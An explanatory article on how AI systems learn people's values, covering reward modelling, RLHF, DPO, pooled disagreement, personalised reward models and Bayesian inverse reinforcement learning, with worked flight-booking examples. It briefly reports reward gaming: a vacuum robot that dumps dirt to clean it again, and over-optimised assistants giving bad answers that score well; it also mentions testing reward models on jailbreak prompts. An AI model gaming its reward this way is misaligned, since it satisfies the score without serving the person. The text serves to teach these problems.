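# How AI systems learn a model of a person's values, and how this relates to reward modelling

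## What does it mean for a machine to learn what a person values?

Software that acts for someone, whether it books travel, answers email or drives a car, needs some representation of what that person wants. Artificial intelligence researchers call the problem of building one "value learning". Much of the work starts from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. The system receives a number, called the reward, for the outcomes it produces, and training shifts it towards behaviour that brings more reward. In a game the reward is the score, but a person's affairs have no score, so the designer has to derive one from what the person says, what they choose and how they rate the results.

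A machine can learn what a person values in two broad ways. Reward modelling trains a network to predict which of two results a person will prefer, then trains the system to produce results that the network predicts the person will like. The other approach keeps several hypotheses about what the person cares about, assigns a degree of belief to each, and treats every remark or choice the person makes as evidence. The two approaches have a lot in common, including the equation that links what people want to what they choose.

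### Preferences, values and reward functions

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another, stated or shown in a choice. A value is something the person cares about that explains many of their preferences and that they may endorse on reflection. For example, a parent might pay extra for a short flight home on a Friday to be there for bedtime, but pick the cheapest flight, with a long layover, in a week when the children are away at camp. The same value, being with their children, explains both of these opposite preferences.

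*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a "thin" concept. Mathematically, a preference is only an ordering of two options. It might represent a disposition to choose, a liking, or an all-things-considered judgement, but none of these includes the person's reason. Without that reason, it is hard to work out what they would want from an option they haven't yet been offered. Health, humour and beauty are "thick" concepts because each both describes a thing and evaluates it.

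Much research ignores the distinction. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described "values", while 82% let preferences stand in for them. Both figures call for some caution. The sample came from papers citing four well-known works on training from human feedback, so it was likely to rely heavily on preferences. The annotators also agreed less often on whether a paper defined value (about 75% of the time) than on whether it worked with preferences or principles (about 85%). Still, researchers do use the word loosely, and a second meaning adds to the confusion. Lambert points out in *The Nature of Preferences* that in reinforcement learning, a "value" is a numerical estimate of future reward and has nothing to do with anyone's principles.

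A reward function assigns each outcome or action a number to represent how good it is for the person. The justification for representing someone's wants with a single number comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If a person's preferences satisfy a few axioms (they can rank any two options, their rankings never run in a circle, and two technical conditions hold), then a single numerical function represents those preferences, and choosing rationally means maximising its expected value. In his course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert argues that essentially none of this holds for the people whose judgements train AI systems, because their preferences drift, depend on framing and sometimes run in circles.

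The requirement that a person can rank any two options is probably the hardest to defend. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may rank neither option above the other without finding them equally good, and scoring each option with a single number cannot represent this. Even a perfectly learned reward function is therefore an approximation of a person's values, though it may be quite a good one for decisions such as choosing flights.

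### Why nobody can simply write the reward function down

For some tasks, it is hard for a programmer to write the rule by hand instead of having the machine learn it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The rule must take the robot's sensor readings as input, and nobody knows how to define a well-scrambled egg in those terms. A programmer can easily write a simpler, approximate rule, but a system that optimises it will often satisfy the rule without doing what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from a textbook, in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for the act of cleaning up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over.

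Trade-offs are a further obstacle, even when people can easily name everything that matters to them. Abbeel and Ng give the example of driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Any driver can list what matters, such as speed, distance from other cars and staying in lane, but hardly anyone could state exactly how much of one they would give up for another. Someone choosing a flight would likewise struggle to say how many pounds an hour is worth, or whether the rate changes if the hour falls at five in the morning.

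Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, attribute the difficulty partly to the user having only an implicit understanding of the objective. Their case for learning the rule instead rests on two assumptions. The first is that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They support this by pointing out that most humans can learn each other's intentions, and that machine learning has worked well for other fuzzy concepts when given enough labelled examples. The second is that for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce it. For example, a passenger can tell a good itinerary from a bad one without being able to search ten thousand fares. They note that this advantage disappears for a yes-or-no question, where judging the answer is as hard as giving it, but returns if the user also asks for an explanation. They present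 both assumptions as hypotheses for research to test.

### From a value to a choice

Suppose an assistant books flights for a traveller. Flight A is cheaper, flight B is shorter, and they are otherwise alike. The traveller's reward function gives each flight a score, and d is B's score minus A's. d might be 2 if the traveller cares mostly about time, or −1 if they care mostly about money.

The assistant cannot observe d. It can observe what the traveller books, and to get from one to the other it needs a human model, meaning an assumption about how a person's values produce their words, choices and ratings. The crudest human model has people always pick the option with the higher score. But then a single slip, one tired click on the wrong flight, would rule out the truth for good. The usual remedy is the logistic choice rule, also called Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people choose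 the better option more often the larger its advantage in score:

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here P(B) is the probability that the traveller picks B, and e is the constant, about 2.718. With d = 2 the rule gives 0.88, so a traveller who cares mostly about time books the short flight about seven times in eight. With d = −1 it gives 0.27, and with d = 0 it gives 0.5.

The formula is a special case of a more general one, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × score). With only two options, this simplifies to 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)). The number β, called the "rationality parameter", sets how reliably choices follow scores. When β is zero, the traveller picks at random, and when β is large, the traveller picks the higher-scoring flight nearly every time. Fixing β at 1, as in the example, amounts to choosing the unit in which d is measured.

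Christiano and colleagues trace their version to the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which came from outside AI and turns paired comparisons into scores. They liken it to the Elo ratings used in chess, where the gap between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. They modify the model by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when one option is far better. For the traveller with d = 2, this lowers the probability of choosing B from 0.88 to 0.84. The traveller's values are the same in both calculations and only the human model differs, so a designer who picks the wrong human model will misjudge those values from the bookings.

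The logistic rule allows for random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects, loss aversion and misjudging small probabilities among the patterns the rule leaves out. If travellers tend to book whatever appears at the top of the screen, and B always appears at the top, an assistant using the plain rule will conclude that they care about time.

A human model is a claim about people in general, while a user model is whatever a system has stored or inferred about one user, including what that user wants. It might include a home airport, a dislike of early departures, or an estimate of d. A user model may be a line in a settings file or a set of probabilities, and even a detailed one can be wrong about the person's values.

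### Three places where beliefs enter

The word "belief" turns up all over this literature and refers to at least three separate things.

One is the system's beliefs about the person's values. In the flight example, the system might assign a 60% probability to the traveller caring mostly about time and 40% to them caring mostly about money. "Belief" here means a probability that the system stores or computes, and implies nothing about whether the system has a mind.

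A person's choices also depend on their beliefs about the world and about the AI. A traveller may book B because they wrongly think it includes a checked bag. An assistant that infers a preference for short flights from that booking has learned something false. Someone who knows that the system is learning from them may also behave differently in order to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person showing a robot how to make coffee. Making a cup as efficiently as possible would teach the robot poorly, so the person would do better to slow down, explain the steps and show where the spare beans are.

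Lastly, people's beliefs about their own values can be incomplete or mistaken. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) describes someone trying different ways of organising a desk to see what works. A robot that treats each arrangement as a settled preference will misjudge what the person wants, because they are still finding out what they prefer.

Distinguishing these is useful because fixing one does not help with the others. An assistant might handle its uncertainty about d perfectly and still make a mistake about the checked bag.

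The phrase "belief-based value model" has no settled meaning. From here on it means a model that holds several hypotheses about what a person values, with a degree of belief in each, and revises those degrees of belief on evidence. The closest established term is "value learning" in a narrow sense. The *Value Learning* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum, defines it as building a learner whose actions take into account many possible sets of values, weighted by their likelihood, and credits the proposal to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. Dewey proposed giving an agent a pool of possible utility functions, with a probability for each, instead of a single function fixed in advance. The definition used here covers only the system's beliefs about the person's values, so a model can meet it and still assume that the person is well informed and knows what they value.

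A reward model, by contrast, is a network trained on human comparisons or ratings to predict a single number. In its basic form, it gives a best estimate of d but does not indicate how far off that estimate might be.

### How the field got here

Economists were inferring what people want from their behaviour long before computer scientists did. The theory of revealed preference holds that a person's choices show what they prefer. Lambert cites the economist Amartya Sen, who criticised the theory in 1973, arguing that choosing something is not the same as preferring it.

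The computational version dates from 1998, when Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning. The problem is to infer a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for good behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first methods for solving it, assuming that the observed behaviour was optimal. They found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well, a difficulty that remains today. To choose among them, they used a rule of thumb that favoured functions under which the observed behaviour scored furthest above the alternatives. Later researchers assumed logistic rather than optimal behaviour, and in 2007 Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir assigned explicit probabilities to the candidate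 reward functions, which makes their method a belief-based value model in the sense just given.

By the mid-2010s some researchers hoped to run inverse reinforcement learning over a vast record of human behaviour, recover a reward function for human values, and train an AI to maximise it, though this looked naive even then. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identified two flaws. If a person wants coffee, a robot that copies their reward function will try to get coffee for itself instead of for them. The person also has no way to teach a robot that only watches. The researchers proposed an assistance game instead, a formal setting in which the human and the assistant share a reward function that only the human knows at the start. The assistant does well only if the human does, so it has a reason to ask what the human wants and the human has a reason to explain.

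Christiano and colleagues took a more practical route a year later. They showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or a video game, asked which was better, and fitted a reward function to the answers. People had to judge less than 1% of the system's behaviour, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Christiano and colleagues remarked that their method could be seen as an assistance game in which the human can only state preferences. Leike and colleagues then set out reward modelling as a research programme that separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it.

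By 2022 the comparison method had become the default under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system to score well on a reward model. It was cruder than what the theorists had proposed, because no human acted alongside the AI while it worked and the training did not account for people being unsure of their own preferences.

Reward modelling seems to have been adopted over assistance games mainly because the games were too hard to apply to large models in complicated settings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proved that an assistant can play such a game optimally while tracking only the current situation and its own beliefs about the reward function, but they warned that the resulting calculation might still be very hard. It is harder still when the person is learning what they like, because the assistant then needs a probability distribution over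 the person's own probability distribution. The standard solvers of the time handled problems of that size poorly. A reward model needs only a set of comparisons and a network to fit them. Lambert finds that writing on RLHF rarely mentions inverse reinforcement learning, although the two problems are closely related, and he attributes this mainly to the engineering path that led to a stable method. He adds that RLHF uses reinforcement learning's optimisers without their guarantees, which assume a fixed reward function rather than a noisy estimate of one.

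## How does reward modelling turn comparisons into a score?

The standard method for language models comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of how it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Before there was a reward model, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The later steps improve on the resulting model.

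The starting model then writes several answers to one prompt, and a contractor ranks them. OpenAI showed contractors between four and nine answers per prompt, because ranking nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model is also a language model. It takes in a prompt and an answer, but its final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. OpenAI then had to find the numbers that best fit the contractors' choices.

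### Fitting the score

The fit uses the logistic choice rule, with σ(d) standing for the probability that a person picks the option whose score is higher by d. If a person preferred answer w to answer l, and the network gives them scores r(w) and r(l), the Bradley–Terry loss for that comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l))

The loss is close to zero when the network scores the preferred answer much higher than the other. It is 0.69 when the scores tie, and it grows as the network scores the rejected answer further above the preferred one. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average loss over all the comparisons.

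Suppose a traveller has chosen between flights A and B four times and booked B three times. As before, d is B's score minus A's. The total loss is 2.77 at d = 0 and 2.51 at d = 2. Its minimum is 2.25, at d = ln 3 (about 1.10), where the logistic rule predicts B three times in four.

If the traveller had booked B all four times, no value of d would be best, because the loss keeps shrinking as d grows. It is 0.51 at d = 2 and 0.03 at d = 5. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single finite answer, but that answer depends on the penalty. If the penalty is half the sum of the squared scores, the four bookings give a d of about 1.5, and if it is a tenth as strong, they give about 3.2.

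### Training the assistant against the score

Once the reward model is ready, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so the assistant learns to maximise

r(answer) − k × log(p(answer) / p₀(answer))

Here p is the probability that the assistant gives this answer, p₀ is the probability that the starting model would have given it, and k sets the strength of the penalty. (Most papers write k as β, but this β is unrelated to the rationality parameter.) The penalty is needed because the reward model is only reliable on answers similar to the ones people compared. An assistant that strays too far from those can give bad answers that score well, a problem known as over-optimisation.

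The best assistant under this objective takes each answer's starting probability, multiplies it by e^(r/k), and rescales so that the probabilities add to one. Say the starting model recommends each flight half the time, and d is 1.10. With k = 1, the trained assistant recommends B 75% of the time. With k = 0.5 it recommends B 90% of the time, and with k = 0.1 it almost never recommends A. The traveller's bookings are the same in each case, so how firmly the assistant acts on a mild preference depends on a setting the designer chose.

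Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the need for a separate reward model. They took the formula for the best possible assistant and solved it for the score, which gives r = k log(p / p₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other. The difference in k log(p / p₀) can therefore replace r(w) − r(l) in the Bradley–Terry loss, and training on that loss adjusts the assistant directly, without reinforcement learning. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, the method, known as DPO, did at least as well as the older pipeline at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. But it keeps the same human model and the same problem with unanimous choices. If the traveller books B every time, the DPO loss keeps falling as the assistant's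 probability of suggesting A approaches zero, however large k is. DPO also gives up some advantages of a separate reward model. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that researchers can test such a model on its own and use it to train on behaviour that nobody has labelled.

### What the score contains

Only differences between scores affect the loss. Scores of 1.10 and 0 for the two flights fit the bookings as well as 101.10 and 100, which add 100 to both. Rafailov and colleagues note that the added amount can even vary from prompt to prompt without changing the predicted choices or the best assistant. So the traveller doesn't necessarily prefer a flight that scores 5 for one request to a hotel that scores 3 for another. A high score also doesn't mean that an option is good, only that it beats the alternatives for the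 same request. Because the zero point is arbitrary, OpenAI set it by convention, shifting the scores so that its contractors' example answers averaged zero.

The score also doesn't reflect how much data it is based on. Three bookings out of four give d = 1.10, and so do 300 out of 400. The standard error is about 1.15 for the first estimate, which is too large to tell whether the traveller prefers B at all, and about 0.12 for the second. Bayesian reward models do track this uncertainty.

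No one can tell from the score whose choices it reflects, either. One traveller who books B three times in four gives the same d as four travellers, three of whom always want B and one of whom always wants A. The single traveller might be happy with either flight, but if an assistant always suggests B to the group of four, it fails the same person every time.

In the InstructGPT work, the score reflected the choices of the contractors, who tried to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted. OpenAI acknowledged that they might have guessed wrong. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. When OpenAI trained reward models on some of the contractors and tested them on the rest, the models predicted the preferred answer 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they had learned from. This is good evidence that the score captured preferences the contractors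 shared, but much weaker evidence that it captured what users wanted, since OpenAI had hired all the contractors from the same two vendors and had given those who labelled its training data detailed instructions. Lambert adds that the fitting method treats each judgement as independent, even though people's preferences can shift as they work through a long series of examples.

### Pooling people who disagree

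Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't given to the reward model, such as who is choosing or what instructions they were following. They proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to comparisons affected by hidden context ranks the options by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people choose it over each of the others.

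Suppose A is a cheap flight with a long layover, B is a short flight that costs more, and C is the same as B but even more expensive. Sixty percent of travellers care about money and rank the flights A, B, C. The other 40% care about time and rank them B, C, A. Fitting a reward model to their pooled choices gives the following result.

| Flight | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Borda count | Fitted score |
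|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | 0 |

B gets the highest score, although only 40% of travellers would choose it over A. The fitted scores imply that 58% would. Without the comparisons involving C, which no traveller would book if B were available, A would have come first.

The rule also gives people a reason to lie. If the travellers who care about money claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would drop to 0.40 and their favourite would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who label RLHF training data have the same incentive.

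Borda count also mostly ignores how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gives students advice on college admissions. Most of the students come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80% who find it a slight nuisance, and 20 to the other 20%. Mentioning the grant is then worth 3.2 on average, but it loses four comparisons in five, so its fitted score is 1.39 lower than the score for leaving it out. Giving more weight to strong preferences is also risky, because the researchers warn that catering to whoever holds the most extreme ones could do a lot of harm.

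The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, a network that can represent any set of scores, and pairs drawn evenly from all the options. The last assumption fails in real pipelines because the language model supplies the answers that people compare, so Borda count only approximately describes what they learn. Pooling is harmless if the hidden context shifts everyone's judgement of every option by the same kind of random amount, because the fitted ranking then matches the ranking by average utility. When the two rankings differ, switching algorithms won't always help, since the paper also proves that no method using only the comparisons can recover the average in every case.

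To test the practical effect, they trained reward models on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which raters judged half of the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They then gave the models pairs of responses to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained on both halves scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. A model trained only on the harmlessness half did so 3.7% of the time, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

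Their remedy, distributional preference learning, has the network output a range of possible scores for each answer, which is wide where raters with different aims would disagree. Ranking answers by the bottom of the range reduced the jailbreak figure to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The improvement came from this cautious ranking, because the same network's jailbreak figure was 32.1% when it ranked answers by their average score. Collecting more comparisons would not narrow a wide range, because the width measures disagreement rather than a shortage of data.

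### Do people add up rewards?

In robotics and games, people usually compare short clips of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person tends to prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, and nearly everyone since has assumed the same. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubt that people judge this way. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In another clip, a car that was about to crash escapes with only a scrape. The first clip has the larger sum of rewards, because the scrape lowers the second clip's total and the first ends before any damage occurs.

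They propose that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. When chance plays no part, it works like this:

regret = best total possible from the start − (reward during the clip + best total still possible from the end)

A clip containing only the best moves has zero regret, and any mistake makes the regret positive. People then choose by the same logistic rule, but with the difference in regret replacing the difference in summed reward.

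The choice between the two assumptions affects identifiability, meaning whether unlimited data would single out one reward function. Here we use a slightly looser test, in which the learned function only has to recommend the same behaviour as the true one. Knox and colleagues proved that it always does if people choose by regret and compare every possible pair of clips many times. Only the best behaviour has zero regret, so it ranks highest, and an observer can infer the right actions from the ranking.

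They also showed that summed reward can fail this test in several ways. Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and the safe option is worth 0. The gamble is worth taking, but it wouldn't be if the prize were 9. Someone who compares outcomes without error will rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing with either prize, so their choices can't show whether to gamble. Occasional mistakes help because people make fewer of them when the difference in value between two outcomes is large, so the error rate reveals the size of that difference.

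A different failure affects tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. If the reward for each step is −1, the agent should reach the goal as quickly as possible. If 2 is added to the reward for every step, each step earns 1, and the agent should avoid the goal forever. But this addition raises the total reward of two equally long clips by the same amount, so comparing such clips cannot distinguish the two reward functions. When each clip is a single step, the comparisons also contain no information about how heavily to discount future rewards.

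To see how people judge, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, with rewards expressed in dollars. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. They measured how badly each assumption predicted these choices by the average Bradley–Terry loss, which is 0.69 for guessing. The loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. Assuming regret also took fewer comparisons to learn a reward function that led to good driving, although both assumptions worked with enough data.

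Regret clearly did better in this experiment, but participants were judging progress towards a goal the researchers had given them, on a single small map. The result may not carry over to judgements based on their own values. Regret also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, and it is harder to compute because the best possible total changes whenever the reward function does. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) attributes the continued use of summed reward to its simplicity and the amount of research built on it.

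The dispute may matter less for chatbots, because the two assumptions lead to the same predictions when both clips begin in the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. This is roughly true of two complete answers to one prompt. The dispute matters more for an assistant that works through a long task in stages while people judge excerpts of its work.

### A score for each person

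Distributional preference learning can show that travellers disagree about a flight, but not which traveller prefers what. To predict an individual's preferences, a reward model also needs some representation of that person as input. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) represents each person as a vector, a short list of numbers. One network, the encoder, takes a few comparisons the person has already made and outputs a mean and a variance for the vector. A second network takes the vector and an option and outputs that person's score for the option. The two networks train together on the Bradley–Terry loss, with a penalty that keeps the vectors close to a standard bell curve. The only extra data they need is a record of which comparisons came from the same person.

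The researchers tested this on simulated users who cared about either helpfulness or honesty. With GPT-2, a small language model, an ordinary reward model predicted the users' choices 49.8% of the time and the personalised one 74.8%. When there were four kinds of user, the figures were 53.5% and 61.5%. These results make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers had removed the pairs on which all the users agreed, and a single score for everybody can do little better than chance on the rest. The simulated users also had far simpler tastes than real people.

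Giving each user their own scores put those scores on very different scales. Poddar and colleagues fixed this by replacing each score with the probability that the user would choose the option over others in the dataset, which amounts to a Borda count for one person. The system could also use the variance to pick the most informative questions about the user, and in simulated robot tasks it then needed only half as many questions. This comes close to a belief-based value model, except that the beliefs are about a vector whose entries have no obvious meaning.

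Several papers build on the idea. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adapts it to federated learning, where data stay on users' devices, and again gives each user a vector with a mean and a variance. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) feeds the vector to the assistant as well, so that it learns to adapt to each user without relying on a description of them in the prompt.

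Other methods encode the person differently. *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes LoRe, a low-rank method from 2025 that learns a small set of reward functions shared by everyone and represents each person as a mixture of them. If the shared functions corresponded to price, speed and comfort, a traveller's mixture might be 20% price, 70% speed and 10% comfort, and the system would need to learn only those weights for that traveller. *EpiPersona* also describes MRM, which uses meta-learning. In general, this means training a model so that a little further training on one person's comparisons is enough to adapt it to them.

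EpiPersona is designed to separate a person's lasting traits from the circumstances of a particular choice. It converts each past comparison into a vector, then replaces the vector with the nearest entry in a codebook that all users share. It represents the person as a set of these entries and combines them with the current request to predict what the person will prefer. Someone who wants brief answers at work and someone who wants them while shopping could share an entry. Other methods summarise the user in text instead of numbers.

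These systems can learn from a few comparisons because they share so much between users, but this sharing also limits whom they can represent. LoRe, for example, can't capture a traveller's refusal to fly over a war zone if no weighted mixture of its shared functions reflects that refusal, however many flights the traveller compares.

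## How can a system hold beliefs about someone's values and revise them?

A belief-based value model has three parts: a set of hypotheses about what the person might value, a prior that gives the degree of belief in each hypothesis before any evidence, and a human model that gives the probability of each remark or choice if a particular hypothesis is true. When the person says or does something, belief shifts towards the hypotheses that made it more likely.

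Suppose the system considers only two hypotheses about the traveller choosing between cheap flight A and short flight B: either time matters most (d = 2) or price does (d = −1). It starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 50%. Under the logistic choice rule, the probability that the traveller books B is 0.88 if time matters most and 0.27 if price does.

### Updating on four bookings

Bayes' rule gives the new belief after each choice:

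P(hypothesis | choice) = P(choice | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(choice)

The vertical bar means "given". P(hypothesis) is the belief before the choice, and the left-hand side is the belief after it, called the posterior. P(choice) is the probability of the choice, averaged over all the hypotheses and weighted by the current belief in each. Dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to one. If the traveller books B, the belief that time matters becomes 0.88 × 0.5 / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.5), or about 0.77. The system then uses this as its starting belief for the next booking.

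Suppose, as before, that the traveller books B three times and A once.

| Booking | Probability if time matters | Probability if price matters | New belief that time matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| A | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

A booking of A is stronger evidence than a booking of B, because someone who cares mostly about time would rarely choose A. The order of the bookings doesn't affect the final 0.85, because the rule multiplies the probabilities.

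A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same bookings gives d = 1.10, which means a 75% chance that the traveller books B next. The belief gives a 79% chance (0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.27), so the two forecasts are close. But the belief also includes a 15% chance that the traveller cares mostly about price, in which case they would book B only 27% of the time. A system that keeps track of this uncertainty can check with the traveller before buying an expensive ticket. A single score of d = 1.32 would give the same 79% forecast but wouldn't show the uncertainty.

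Updating a belief also works when every choice is the same, whereas fitting a score then requires a penalty. After four bookings of B, the belief that time matters rises to 0.99. However, the calculation can only choose among the hypotheses it has. If the traveller's true d is 1.10, both hypotheses are wrong, yet after 300 bookings of B out of 400 the system would be almost certain that this person books B 88% of the time.

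### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Behaviour often takes many steps, and a step may only make sense because of where it leads. Someone who takes a slow bus to a distant airport probably doesn't love buses. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore judge each action by its long-term consequences. For any candidate reward function R, they calculate Q*, the total reward the person can expect after taking the action and then behaving as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. Their human model is a version of the logistic rule:

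P(action | situation, R) is proportional to e^(α × Q*(situation, action, R))

Here α plays the role of the rationality parameter β. The system multiplies these probabilities over all observed steps and then by the prior for R, which gives the posterior up to a constant. This assumes that the person is trying to maximise reward and doesn't change strategy along the way, an assumption that fails for someone still trying out ways to organise a desk.

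The prior lets a designer add knowledge about the task. If most situations probably carry almost no reward, the prior can favour rewards near zero. If the task involves reaching a few goals, it can favour rewards that are either high or low. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's original algorithm is a special case of theirs. When the observed behaviour is optimal and fully specified, the original algorithm returns the single most probable reward function under a particular prior that favours rewards near zero.

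Ramachandran and Amir (2007) argue that the most probable reward function is often a poor summary of the system's beliefs, because the posterior tends to have several separate peaks, each a different explanation of the behaviour. The mean is usually more representative. They also prove that a system that must commit to one way of acting under its current beliefs minimises its expected loss by acting optimally for the mean reward function.

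"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method on two simulated, imperfect agents in random decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 situations. One agent had stopped learning before its behaviour was optimal, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered the rewards substantially more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the behaviour it recommended was better under the true rewards. The agents made mistakes, but they pursued the rewards the method was meant to recover, so the test gives little evidence about how it would work for people whose values are harder to define.

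### Choosing the next question

A system that measures its own uncertainty can work out which question would help most. The usual measure is entropy, the sum of −p × log₂(p) over the hypotheses, where p is the probability the system assigns to each. For two hypotheses, entropy ranges from 0 bits when the system is certain to 1 bit when the odds are even. If the system assigns one of them a probability of 0.85, entropy is 0.61 bits.

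The expected information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, weighted by the probability of each answer. Suppose the system can ask the traveller to choose between A and B again, or between two flights that differ twice as much in both time and price. If scores change in proportion to time and price, the second pair has d = 4 when time matters and d = −2 when price does.

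| Question | Belief in "time" if they pick the shorter flight | Belief in "time" if they pick the cheaper flight | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B again | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.17 bits |
| Twice the difference | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.41 bits |

The starker choice is more than twice as informative, because the two kinds of traveller would almost always answer it differently. Asking whether they prefer a window or an aisle seat would reveal nothing, because neither hypothesis affects the answer. But all these figures depend on the human model. If the starker choice includes a fare that no real traveller would pay, travellers will choose the cheaper flight whatever they value, and the system will draw the wrong conclusion.

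Some questions reduce uncertainty that doesn't matter in practice. *VISTA* (2026), a method for inferring a user's values from a few survey answers, therefore picks the question whose answer is expected to give the most information about the later responses it needs to predict. It stops asking when the expected information from the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of that from the best question at the start.

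An assistant can also learn from how people react to its advice. De Peuter and Kaski's *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* describes one that holds beliefs about a person's biases as well as their reward function. It models the person as thinking of an action and then deciding, by the logistic rule, whether to switch to the suggested one. The assistant learns most from suggestions that different kinds of people would react to differently, and it takes this into account when planning what to suggest. In simulations of planning day trips and managing inventory, it helped more than an assistant that ignored biases.

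*Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends the assistance game so that the human also estimates what the robot currently believes about her preferences and can choose actions that correct those beliefs.

### When there are too many hypotheses to list

A system learning a real person's values has to consider more than two hypotheses. If the person can place any weight on each of ten features, there are infinitely many, and the average in Bayes' rule becomes too hard to calculate exactly. Ramachandran and Amir deal with this by sampling. Their algorithm takes a random walk through the possible reward functions, moving to a neighbour with a probability that depends on how probable the neighbour is compared with the current function. The walk visits more probable functions more often, so averaging the functions it visits approximates the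 posterior mean. The algorithm uses only ratios of probabilities, so it never has to calculate the average in Bayes' rule.

A particle filter suits evidence that arrives one piece at a time. It keeps a collection of specific guesses about the person's values, called particles. Each particle might specify how much importance the person gives to price, time and comfort. After each choice the person makes, the filter multiplies each particle's weight by the probability that someone with those values would have made that choice. It then replaces the unlikely particles with new ones near the likely ones. The new particles need some random variation because reweighting alone can't find the person's values if no existing particle is close to them.

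*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) combines a particle filter with GPT-4 in a system called OPEN. For news recommendations, GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. The ranking sets the prior, which allows a wider range of opinions about more important features. The particle filter then finds the comparison with the highest expected information gain, and GPT-4 turns it into a question with example articles. The reader's answer updates the particles.

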